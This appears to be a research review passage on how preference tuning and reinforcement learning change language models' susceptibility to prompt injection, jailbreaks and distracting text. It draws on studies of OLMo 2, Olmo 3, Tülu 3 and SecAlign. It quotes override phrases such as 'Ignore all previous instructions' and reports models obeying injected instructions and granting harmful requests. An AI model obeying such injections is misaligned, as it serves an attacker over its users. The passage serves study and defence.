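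Developers therefore have good reason to clean the preference data and little reason to skip preference tuning, even for reasoning models. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3's reasoning model directly on the preferred answers, its scores fell on every task, but DPO on the full pairs raised them. Reinforcement learning also led to better results when it started from the DPO checkpoint rather than the SFT one.

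The term "mislabelled" is debatable. Many people would prefer the turnip insult to a refusal, so GPT-4o's choice on that pair looks defensible. A model that learns from many such pairs may stop refusing silly requests but also start granting some that it should refuse. Part of the drop in needless refusals and part of the rise in harmful answers would then have the same cause, and undoing that rise would bring back some needless refusals. The published examples are too few to show how many of the top-ranked pairs are clear mistakes.

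### How far the OLMo 2 result reaches

Xiao and Aranguri studied only OLMo because, when they started, it was the only model family for which everything needed for such retraining was public. Its developer, Ai2, publishes the preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. The exact prompts that work against OLMo 2 may not work on other models. Chang and colleagues found that when two small models came from different pretraining runs, the best of 91 jailbreak templates against one was also the best against the other in only 27% of cases.

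OLMo 2 also answers without a long chain of thought. Such reasoning might lead to the conclusion that a word limit doesn't make a harmful request acceptable, or it might lead the model to comply. The measurements go only as far as the DPO checkpoint, but the released model was then trained with RLVR.

The experiment does not show that DPO makes a model lose its place in a maths problem or follow an instruction hidden in a document. In the nearest test of that kind, by Ravulapalli and Chadha, OLMo 2 was slightly better after DPO than before at picking the right item out of several similar ones.

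Two further results suggest that the problem isn't confined to OLMo 2. Xiao and Aranguri applied the same method to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found a group of harmful role-play prompts on which harmful answers rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. They chose these prompts because the DPO checkpoint did worse on them, so the figures exaggerate the average change. Role-play is also a jailbreak rather than a distractor. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, also ran DPO on Llama 3.1 models using the preference data from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. General performance improved, but the models became less robust to certain harmful requests. The weakness appeared in models with a different pretraining history, although the preference data came from the institute that developed OLMo 2.

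### The same method with different pairs

DPO's effect on safety depends on who wrote the answers, as expected if the pairs matter more than the algorithm. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time and changed only the source of the answers.

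In the safest version, the model wrote all of the answers itself and a reward model chose the best and worst. In the least safe versions, the preferred answer came from a person or a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and the rejected answer came from the model being trained. Versions that drew both answers from a pool of models fell in between. All of the versions scored about the same on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the difference in safety.

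Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a model can tell the two answers in a pair apart. When one answer came from GPT-4o and the other from the model itself, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the two sets of answers. The model seems to have learned GPT-4o's style rather than anything about safety. OLMo 2's pairs also came from a mix of models, but Wang and colleagues tested ordinary jailbreak prompts with no harmless instruction attached, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

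The source of the pairs matters for sycophancy too. About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs compare a strong model's answer with one from a weaker related model, and GPT judged most of the rest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that training on the GPT-judged pairs alone made the model agree with users' opinions less often than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone. But GPT-judged pairs caused problems in OLMo 2, so neither way of making pairs is safe in general. Developers can also use DPO to reduce distraction by choosing pairs that favor answers that ignore a planted instruction.

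### Refusals that DPO erodes

Preference data that contains nothing about safety can still weaken refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made several copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from early in its pretraining and trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful scenarios. They then gave every copy the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that mainly rewards helpfulness.

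After SFT, the copies all refused close to 90% of harmful requests. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy last trained on web pages, 24.0 in the copy last trained on safety text, and 37.8 in a copy with no extra training. The standard tests after SFT did not predict this difference.

The order of the texts also mattered. Two copies read the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The one that read the safety text last lost about 21 points on average, and the one that read it first lost about 36. However, the copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests.

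These losses are much larger than any in OLMo 2 7B, which still refused the bare requests after DPO. The amount of pretraining probably explains part of the gap. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy near the end of pretraining, after about 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion. After the same DPO, it still refused about 85% of harmful requests, compared with roughly 57% for the early copy trained on web text. The benefit of training on safety text last also shrank, from 9.1 points to about 0.5.

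An older result with nearly the same preference data fits this reading. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a Llama 2 model scored 91.8 for safety after SFT and 91.9 after training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Training on smaller subsets gave scores from 87.5 to 92.2. The safety tests differ from those of Lu and colleagues, but they would very likely have shown a 30-point loss. DPO on helpfulness data doesn't always weaken refusals, and the size of the effect depends on the model as well as the pairs.

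Other kinds of training can cause this erosion too. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two of the early copies on a checkable task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The copy with web text lost 16.9 points of refusal and the copy with safety text lost 6.1, although both learned the task equally well. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Goodfire found a harmful request that the model refused in all of 50,000 attempts before RLVR and granted about once in 100 attempts afterwards. This is only one request, but it shows that RLVR can open such a gap too.

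### Learned habits across the Tülu 3 checkpoints

A harmless feature of a prompt can also trigger a habit that lowers accuracy. *Chunky Post-Training* traced several such habits in Tülu 3 to patterns in its SFT data. Many of the maths examples written in LaTeX had answers that used SymPy, a Python library. When the researchers rewrote ordinary maths questions in LaTeX, the model used SymPy 50% more often. It can't run Python, so it made up SymPy's output, and its accuracy fell.

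In a second test, they presented 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples. The model's answers became 70% shorter, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data. This result is closer than harmful compliance to the accuracy losses researchers measure with puzzles, because only the irrelevant wrapping around the questions changed.

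The researchers followed three such habits through the checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to see what DPO does to them. The model had learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, to write code without an introduction when a prompt said "Write a Python function", and to use a certain kind of maths solution when a question was elaborately framed. They measured how much more often each habit appeared with its trigger in the prompt than without it.

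DPO and RLVR strengthened these habits in some cases and weakened them in others. The researchers suggest that the changes might depend on what the preference pairs reward, but they didn't test this. On this evidence, preference tuning neither creates these distractions nor reliably removes them.

### Before and after the whole of post-training

Post-training as a whole makes models much less likely to obey an injected instruction. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell Qwen3-4B to act as a customer service agent for a fictional company and to discuss nothing else. They sent it 300 injections, some as blunt as "Ignore all previous instructions" and others hidden in a story. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, complied with 65% of them, and the post-trained model complied with 28%.

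Both versions of the model represented the difference between injections and ordinary questions, since a simple classifier reading first-layer activations separated the two perfectly in either version. Post-training changed how the model used that information.

The comparison is coarse, however. A base model has not been trained to follow a system prompt, so part of the improvement may come from the post-trained model learning to keep to any role it receives. The user also sent these injections directly, whereas in most real attacks they arrive inside a document. When Wen and colleagues hid instructions in retrieved text, the post-trained model complied with 25% of them, but they did not report the base model's rate. Thinking was off in these tests.

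A large overall improvement can also hide a decline at one training stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
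| Direct-answer line, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Direct-answer line, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning line, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning line, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought most of the improvement in both lines. DPO then raised the rate of unsafe answers in both, and reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Compared with its results after SFT, the reasoning line finished slightly safer on one benchmark and slightly less safe on the other. These prompts contain no added instruction, so they measure general harmful compliance, not distraction.

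The result for the reasoning line seems inconsistent with the developers' own safety tests, in which the same model's score rose after DPO. Whether safety scores fall after DPO, and by how much, depends on which harmful requests a benchmark contains.

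## Proposed explanations and how they fare

Comparing checkpoints shows at which training stage a weakness appears, but not what in that stage caused it. Four possible causes fit at least some of the results: a habit of long reasoning, a habit of obeying any instruction, training on prompts that contain only the task, and a side effect of suppressing bad behaviour. More than one could contribute, and they lead to different predictions.

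### Persistence on the wrong task

RLVR made OLMo 2 more distractible, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer responses may be the reason. RLVR rewards correct answers, and responses tend to get longer as training goes on. A model that has learned to keep generating text on a hard problem may also keep generating text on an injected puzzle.

If that is right, distracted responses should be longer than clean ones, puzzles that take more work to solve should lower accuracy more, and a command without a puzzle should have little effect. These predictions can be checked against the response lengths in the Amazon benchmark. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens in the reasoning and answer, then the accuracy in per cent.

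| Injection | R1, MMLU-Redux | R1, tool use | Llama 8B, IFEval | Qwen-3-8B, MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 941 / 89.2 | 347 / 49.8 | 2,110 / 56.4 | 1,790 / 84.0 |
| Plain command | 542 / below 1 | 533 / 46.2 | 2,085 / 53.3 | 927 / 1.6 |
| Brackets | 1,381 / below 1 | 1,195 / 44.2 | 2,671 / 44.4 | 1,774 / 1.2 |
| Arithmetic | 1,649 / below 1 | 1,086 / 38.4 | 3,281 / 35.2 | 1,318 / below 1 |
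| Logic | 3,373 / below 1 | 1,719 / 19.6 | 13,989 / 25.8 | 1,573 / 2.6 |
| Competition maths | 4,928 / below 1 | 3,343 / 22.3 | 14,865 / 16.1 | 3,090 / 3.5 |
| Coding | 4,739 / below 1 | 3,994 / 9.2 | 28,718 / 10.2 | 4,023 / 12.8 |

The Llama results on IFEval match the prediction very well, since accuracy falls every time responses get longer. On coding puzzles, the average response length is close to the study's limit of 32,768 tokens, so at least two thirds of the responses must have run past 20,000 tokens. Many probably ended before the model gave an answer. R1's results on tool use follow nearly the same pattern.

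The results on MMLU-Redux don't fit the persistence explanation. R1 wrote 941 tokens on a clean question, 1,649 with an arithmetic puzzle and only 542 with a plain command, yet it scored below 1% with either injection. Its failure with the command isn't due to persistence, because it wrote less than usual. Qwen-3-8B did best with coding puzzles, which drew its longest responses.

The explanation was meant for OLMo 2, but that model's scores don't support it either. With the swapped column labels corrected, RLVR lowered accuracy on MMLU-Redux by 12.3 points with bracket puzzles, 9.0 with arithmetic and 2.2 with coding. R1's responses were shortest for brackets and arithmetic and among the longest for coding. Scores near zero have little room to fall, but coding also had the smallest loss as a share of the earlier score (43%, against 93% for arithmetic). The table comparing the two checkpoints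 lists accuracy but not response length, so it can't show whether RLVR made OLMo 2 spend longer on the puzzles.

The Llama model raises a different problem because it only imitated R1's output, yet it wrote the longest responses of any model in the benchmark. Persistence can evidently come from supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought.

### Irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Other kinds of distractor have the opposite effect on length. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on problems from an Olympiad-level mathematics benchmark and a graduate-level science benchmark. It presented the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as a later question in a chat, and beside an unrelated problem in the same message.

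The models wrote less in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on the mathematics problems when they came later in a chat. The largest cut was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on science questions in a chat, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Accuracy fell much more for gpt-oss-120b. With Shakespeare in front of the science questions, it wrote 66% less and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

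The effect was stronger with thinking on. Shakespeare distractor text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's responses to maths problems by 53% in thinking mode and by 19% with thinking off. Asking for maximum effort didn't help much. It made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more with or without the distractor, so the reduction stayed at 51%.

Rodionov and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model after each training stage on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the average number of reasoning tokens.

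| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Later in a chat | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 94.5 / 2,671 | 91.4 / 1,908 | 89.1 / 1,611 | 90.2 / 1,829 |
| After DPO | 93.5 / 3,051 | 91.0 / 2,437 | 88.7 / 2,395 | 89.7 / 2,286 |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 95.2 / 3,664 | 93.2 / 2,859 | 92.2 / 2,788 | 92.1 / 2,851 |

Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning, as the persistence explanation assumes, and so did DPO, but neither visibly weakened the model's ability to cope with irrelevant text. DPO lowered accuracy under distraction by at most half a point, or about two questions in 500, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 2 to 4 points. The drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant text shrank at each stage in all three conditions. All of these changes are within the margin of error. The SFT checkpoint also cut its reasoning the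 most, by 29% to 40%, compared with 20% to 25% after DPO and 22% to 24% at the end of training.

The two sets of results are consistent if the effect depends on the kind of distractor. A planted puzzle gives the model extra work, which probably causes much of the damage on tool use and IFEval. A Shakespeare passage contains no task, and Rodionov and colleagues found only brief remarks in the reasoning that it was irrelevant. Models also spent less effort on each problem when given a legitimate second one, so a general tendency to keep writing can't fully explain the results.

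### Obeying any instruction in the prompt

Post-training rewards answers that do what the prompt asks. In most training data, every instruction comes from one legitimate user, so a model that obeys whatever instruction it finds gets the same reward as one that checks where the instruction came from. This explanation predicts that a bare command will work as well as a puzzle, that skill at following instructions won't protect a model, and that models will obey text that looks like an instruction even without an attacker.

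The short responses to plain commands support the prediction about them. A model that has decided to choose option E doesn't need to work through the question, which would explain why R1 and Qwen-3-8B wrote about half as much as usual. When R1 judged pairs of answers, its responses also shrank, from 933 tokens to 519, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 2.6%. Obedience explains much less of the results on tool use, where plain commands barely lowered most models' scores.

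In an early benchmark, *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested whether skill at following instructions protects a model from prompt injection. They asked eight models to answer questions from search results, and planted a different question at the end of the results that the same text could answer. The system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions inside the search results. The researchers compared accuracy on the user's question with and without the planted one, and checked which of the two the model had answered.

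Among the eight models, skill at following instructions neither protected them against injection nor reliably made them more vulnerable. Zephyr-7B was the least robust, although it scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for general instruction following, ahead of several larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the highest listed score, 92.7%, and was no more robust than smaller models. But Claude 2 scored 91.4% and was among the most robust, while Alpaca-7B scored 26.5% and was among the least.

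The same results are mixed evidence that preference tuning makes models more susceptible. Zephyr was tuned with DPO and Llama 2 chat with RLHF, whereas Vicuna-33B, the most robust open model, was trained to imitate users' conversations with ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, the most robust models overall, had preference tuning too. The models also differ in size and pretraining, and they are now three years old.

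When Li and colleagues put "Ignore my previous instructions" before the planted question, the three most robust models lost more accuracy than they had without the phrase, while the weakest models hardly changed. The researchers conclude that models with a better grasp of the prompt are easier to redirect with the right phrase. The weakest models may also have had little accuracy left to lose.

Models show the same behavior without an attacker on DIM-Bench, a benchmark built by Hwang and colleagues. In each of its 2,000 items, a model must rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a text that is itself a question or a request. The table gives the average share of items on which six models did the assigned task.

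| What the text contained | Share handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Maths problem | 73.8% |
| Request for code | 61.2% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 49.3% |
| Multiple-choice question about social bias | 20.8% |
| Passage followed by a question about it | 5.1% |

The usual failure on the last kind of text was to answer the question. GPT-4o failed all 100 rewriting items that used such texts. GPT-4o also judged the whole benchmark, but output length provided a check that didn't depend on its judgments. A rewritten passage should be about as long as the original, and the original passages averaged more than 700 tokens, yet most outputs had fewer than 200.

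More capable models were not consistently better. Averaged over the 20 combinations of job and text, GPT-4o scored 47%, slightly above the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 at 46% and below the cheaper GPT-4o-mini at 56%. Scores were lower on longer passages, with GPT-4o translating 31% of the shortest correctly and 2% of the longest.

Hwang and colleagues also tested prompt-based fixes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using translation tasks. Telling the model to treat any embedded question as text raised its score on reasoning questions only from 70% to 75%, and asking it to think step by step raised the score to 72%. Putting the real instruction after the text cut its score on code requests from 82% to 8%. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation, given by both Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, that injections work best at the end of a prompt because models simply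 prefer the latest instruction.

DIM-Bench shows that obeying injected instructions is widespread among models, but it doesn't compare models before and after any training stage. Wen and colleagues did make that comparison with Qwen3-4B and found that post-training more than halved the rate at which it obeyed injections, which suggests that post-training helps overall. Tuning seems to teach models something about whose instructions to follow, but not enough to make them reliably ignore injections.

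Obedience could still explain the change in OLMo 2, because its RLVR stage included prompts on which the model was rewarded for meeting stated constraints exactly. A simple test that would help distinguish this explanation from persistence is to give the two OLMo 2 checkpoints plain commands without puzzles. The difference between the checkpoints should mostly disappear if persistence causes it, and remain if obedience does.

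### Training on clean prompts

During reinforcement learning on clean problems, the model writes its own chain of thought, which nearly always addresses the right question. The model therefore gets little practice at checking whether the reasoning so far belongs to the task. If this explanation is right, a model should recognise a stray passage when asked about it, but continue from the same passage when it appears in its own reasoning.

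Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this split in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They took reasoning about a different question and either showed it to a model for assessment or placed it at the start of the model's own chain of thought. The main test used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on R1's output. The larger ones recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. When their own chain of thought began with unhelpful reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 92% of its normal level.

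Larger models were less accurate when the irrelevant passage was short. With only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, it continued the irrelevant reasoning. In 29, it checked its work at least once, but it checked only the current line of reasoning and never detected that it was answering the wrong question.

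A test with harmful requests suggests that models treat text in their reasoning differently from text in the prompt. The smallest models were best at resisting a harmful request placed in their chain of thought, but when nearly the same text came from the user, the larger R1-trained models did better than the smaller ones.

Von Recum and colleagues later found that models mostly recover, which seems to contradict this, but they interrupted reasoning that was already under way. They changed each model's own correct chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, so the model always had some sound reasoning about the right question to return to. They call the earlier set-up less realistic and closer to a prompt attack, because none of the injected text came from the model's own work.

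Their scoring was also more forgiving. They used problems that every model could already solve, sampled eight continuations of each altered chain, and counted the model as robust if at least five were right.

One of their own side experiments reproduces the earlier weakness. After some alterations, they added the word "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider. On logic problems, this raised the robust share by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated chain of thought had appeared 10% of the way in, and by 6.7 points at 90%. After an incorrect step, the gain was under one point at every position. Models must therefore have failed fairly often when unrelated reasoning came early, which is close to the case Yang and colleagues tested.

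The disagreement about model size is also smaller than it looks. Von Recum and colleagues found that larger models recover better, but most of that trend comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the others performed about alike. Yang and colleagues left that model out of their comparison, which started at 7 billion parameters.

Models seem to recover from alterations to their reasoning by expressing doubt. Von Recum and colleagues found that 15% of sentences normally questioned the preceding reasoning, and that this share jumped after most alterations. Rewording the chain in a more assertive style lowered it to about 8%. Most models then wrote much less, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change, even though the content was still correct.

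Recovering from a distractor can take a lot of extra reasoning. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph in the middle of a model's reasoning lengthened the rest of it by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

Irrelevant text in the prompt appears to suppress doubt. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished chains of thought and had Qwen3-32B regenerate the endings with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt.

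| Irrelevant tokens in the prompt | Reasoning ended within 64 tokens | "Wait" appeared | "But" appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 | 46% | 5% | 20% |

The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the text in the prompt must have caused the difference. The model also reported more confidence in the same chains of reasoning, all written without irrelevant text in the prompt, when such text was added. It gave them its top confidence rating 62% of the time with a clean prompt and 90% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. Most of the shortening happens after the model reaches its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

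Forcing models to recheck their work helped only partly. The researchers took chains of thought written with a Shakespeare passage in the prompt and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the passage still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, compared with 72.7% on clean prompts. The irrelevant text made checking less effective as well as less frequent.

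These results support the idea that self-checking is a skill models learn under narrow conditions and apply unreliably outside them. They don't support the stronger claim that a model accepts whatever is in its chain of thought. QwQ-32B recovered in at least 97% of cases whether it continued its own reasoning or a weaker model's, and its output often included doubts about inserted text.

It is also unclear whether clean training prompts cause the weakness. Language models learn in pretraining to continue a passage in the same vein, so later training may simply fail to correct this tendency. Training on prompts that contain distractors does reduce distraction, but that doesn't prove that clean prompts caused it.

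### Sharper separation of good and bad behaviour

The most mathematical explanation comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. The framework concerns bad behaviour in general, such as abusive or dishonest answers. The paper suggests that RLHF may make such behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

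The framework gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behaviour such as politeness. It then treats the language model as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = a\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-a)\,P_{\text{good}}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. A prompt $s$ changes the weights according to how likely each component was to produce it:

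$$\frac{\text{weight of bad}}{\text{weight of good}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}$$

Text that is likely under the bad component but unlikely under the good one therefore shifts the whole model towards the bad component. The key assumption is that the two stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from the bad component raises the log odds in its favour by more than some fixed amount $b$ on average, however long the prompt already is. The bad component's average score must also be at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.

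Under those assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists that brings the model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$. Its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac{1}{a} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The length grows only with the logarithm of $1/a$, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds a fixed number of sentences. The result stops applying only if the bad behaviour is removed entirely ($a = 0$).

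A simpler calculation shows how tuning could backfire. Suppose that each adverse sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by exactly $e^b$. The two components are equally likely after $n$ sentences, where

$$n = \frac{\ln\bigl((1-a)/a\bigr)}{b}$$

Consider a hypothetical model that has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$ before tuning. Provoking it into misbehaving takes $\ln 9 / 0.5$, or about 4.4 sentences. Suppose tuning makes the bad component a hundred times rarer, with $a = 0.001$, but also much more distinct, with $b = 2$. The tuned model misbehaves far less often when unprovoked, but provoking it takes slightly fewer sentences, $\ln 999 / 2$ or about 3.5.

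Tuning helps against this kind of attack unless it increases $b$ by a larger factor than it increases the logarithm of the odds against bad behaviour. With $a$ at 0.001, the tuned model would need more than 4.4 sentences if $b$ had stayed below about 1.6.

Wolf and colleagues present the claim about RLHF as a conjecture, and RLHF does not appear in the theorem. Their evidence comes from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy to show a bad trait, used it as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed its output to the ordinary chat model. The chat model drifted towards the copy's behaviour after about three sentences, as their fitted values predicted. When they repeated the test on the pretrained model, which had no alignment training, the estimate of $b$ was about a fifth as large for both traits they tried.

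A fivefold rise in $b$ is large enough that, in the simplified calculation, a model starting at $a = 0.1$ would have to reduce $a$ to about 1 in 59,000 to stay as hard to provoke as before. But the fitted values are rough, and a model's real components can't be measured. Part of the rise in $b$ could also occur because a chat model tends to concentrate its probability on a few ways of answering, so almost any unusual text may look sharply different from what it would write.

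The theorem also omits most of what matters for distraction. It states that a harmful prompt exists, and the proof builds that prompt from text that the bad component would write. Distractors such as Shakespeare, a word limit or an arithmetic puzzle are not samples of bad behaviour, and the framework does not imply that they should make bad behaviour more likely. Defining the bad behaviour as "does injected tasks" would make the theorem cover prompts full of examples of a model doing injected tasks, but not a single planted command. The closest real case is OpenAI's attack that filled the prompt with examples of wrong answers, which failed when the model thought for longer.

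The basic result covers only the next sentence after the prompt, so it doesn't account for thinking. In an extension to conversations, the model's own well-behaved replies shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so an attacker needs more text in total. A chain of thought that notices the attack might work the same way, though Wolf and colleagues don't analyse this case.

After DPO, OLMo 2 refused nearly all bare harmful requests but granted some when a harmless instruction followed. This resembles what the conjecture predicts, but the instruction contained no bad behaviour that could shift the odds, and retraining showed that most of the effect came from mislabelled preference pairs. A proper test of the conjecture would require estimating $a$ and $b$ for the same model just before and just after preference tuning. The Llama 2 comparison spans all of post-training, so it can't separate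 the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

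## Training that reduces distraction, and what it costs

Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning can all make a model harder to distract if the training data contain distractors. How well they work depends at least as much on how the researchers built the data as on the algorithm. Several methods also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, which a count of failed attacks doesn't measure.

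### Imitating answers that ignored the puzzle

Zhang and colleagues built their defence from the same injections they had used to attack. They took prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data, inserted puzzles of every type at varying positions, and had three stronger reasoning models answer. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged whether each answer was correct and had ignored the injection. The researchers dropped prompts that every model handled well. After people and GPT-OSS-120B filtered the data further, 5,100 good answers remained for SFT, along with 1,500 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer stays on task and the rejected one is wrong or distracted.

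They trained four small open models with SFT alone, with DPO alone, and with SFT followed by DPO. They then tested the models with the three hard puzzle types placed in the middle of the message.

DPO alone had little effect, changing average accuracy under distraction by between −4.1 and +1.3 points over the four models and five benchmarks. SFT alone had a much larger effect, as this table of changes in points shows.

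| Model | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | IFEval | Tool use (BFCL) | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (trained on R1 output) | +8.3 | +4.0 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +47.0 | +47.0 | +3.2 | +15.2 | +28.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +51.3 | +47.2 | +8.9 | +19.7 | +48.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | +47.3 | +40.8 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +7.9 |

Adding DPO after SFT moved these scores by a further −0.7 to +4.9 points. The two stages together raised Llama's IFEval score by about 2 points, to 18.9%. The paper's summary table instead gives a gain of 39.9 points, to 56.6%, because it adds Llama's scores with competition maths (16.5%), coding (18.1%) and logic puzzles (22.0%) when it should average them.

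The training protected the model only partially. After both stages, Qwen-3-8B scored 57.8% on MMLU-Redux with a puzzle in the prompt and 82.1% without one. On tool use, its score with a puzzle was close to its score without one, at 51.1% and 53.4%. On IFEval, it scored 46.8% with puzzles and 85.6% without, and it still wrote about 10,000 tokens per distracted prompt, compared with about 4,100 per clean one, so it was probably still working on many of the puzzles.

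Clean accuracy changed fairly little. After both stages, tool-use scores fell by 1 to 4 points in all four models, and scores on the other four benchmarks moved by less than 3 points in either direction. The bigger drawback was longer responses. Phi's answers to clean MMLU-Redux questions grew from about 2,200 tokens to 10,800, and Llama's clean judgements grew from about 400 to 3,900. Both models may have learned to write longer responses from the wordier models they imitated.

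SFT used more than three times as many examples as DPO, so this experiment doesn't show that SFT is better in general. DPO can protect a model very well when it uses more pairs, made in a different way.

### Preference tuning against injected instructions

SecAlign (Sizhe Chen et al., 2025) applies DPO to prompts that contain an injection. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a product review that ends with an order to print a certain word. DPO trains the model to prefer the summary over an answer that prints the word.

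Its successor, SecAlign++, adds a separate, marked section to the prompt format for untrusted text, so that the model can learn to treat text there as data. It also randomly places the injection before or after the real content, because if it always came at the end, the model could learn to ignore the end. The model itself writes both answers in each pair. The preferred answer is its response to the real instruction alone, and the rejected answer is its response to the injected instruction alone.

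In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested SecAlign++ on Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model, using two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which outside content, such as emails and web pages, sometimes includes legitimate instructions that the agent needs to follow.

SecAlign++ cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.1% on AgentDojo and from 53.4% to 1.0% on AgentDyn. Its training data were single questions with no tool calls, so the effect carried over to a quite different setting. But the share of tasks Gemma completed without an attack also fell, from 84.5% to 77.3% on AgentDojo and from 61.7% to 45.6% on AgentDyn.

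### How DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer

Part of the reason may lie in the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers. Take $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for SecAlign++ in these tests, and suppose that both answers start with a log-likelihood of −10. After some training, the preferred answer is at −12 and the rejected one at −20. Then

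$$s(y_w) = 0.1\,(-12+10) = -0.2, \qquad s(y_l) = 0.1\,(-20+10) = -1.0$$

The scores differ by 0.8, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.37. It started at 0.69, so by this measure training is going well, even though the preferred answer is now about 7.4 times less likely than before ($e^2$). The rejected answer's probability fell by a much larger factor. The probability that both lost went to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones.

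Dhouib and colleagues work out when a single training step has this effect. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, meaning the directions in which a small change to the weights raises each one fastest. A DPO step moves the weights by $\alpha(g_w - g_l)$ for some small positive $\alpha$, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \alpha\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \alpha\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

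Both likelihoods fall when $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 < g_w\cdot g_l < \lVert g_l\rVert^2$. In this case, the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways, but the rejected one depends on them more strongly, so lowering its likelihood also lowers the preferred answer's. For example, with two weights, $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 0.5)$ satisfy the condition. The preferred answer's log-likelihood falls by $\alpha$ and the rejected one's by $2.25\alpha$, so the gap widens by $1.25\alpha$ while both answers become less likely.

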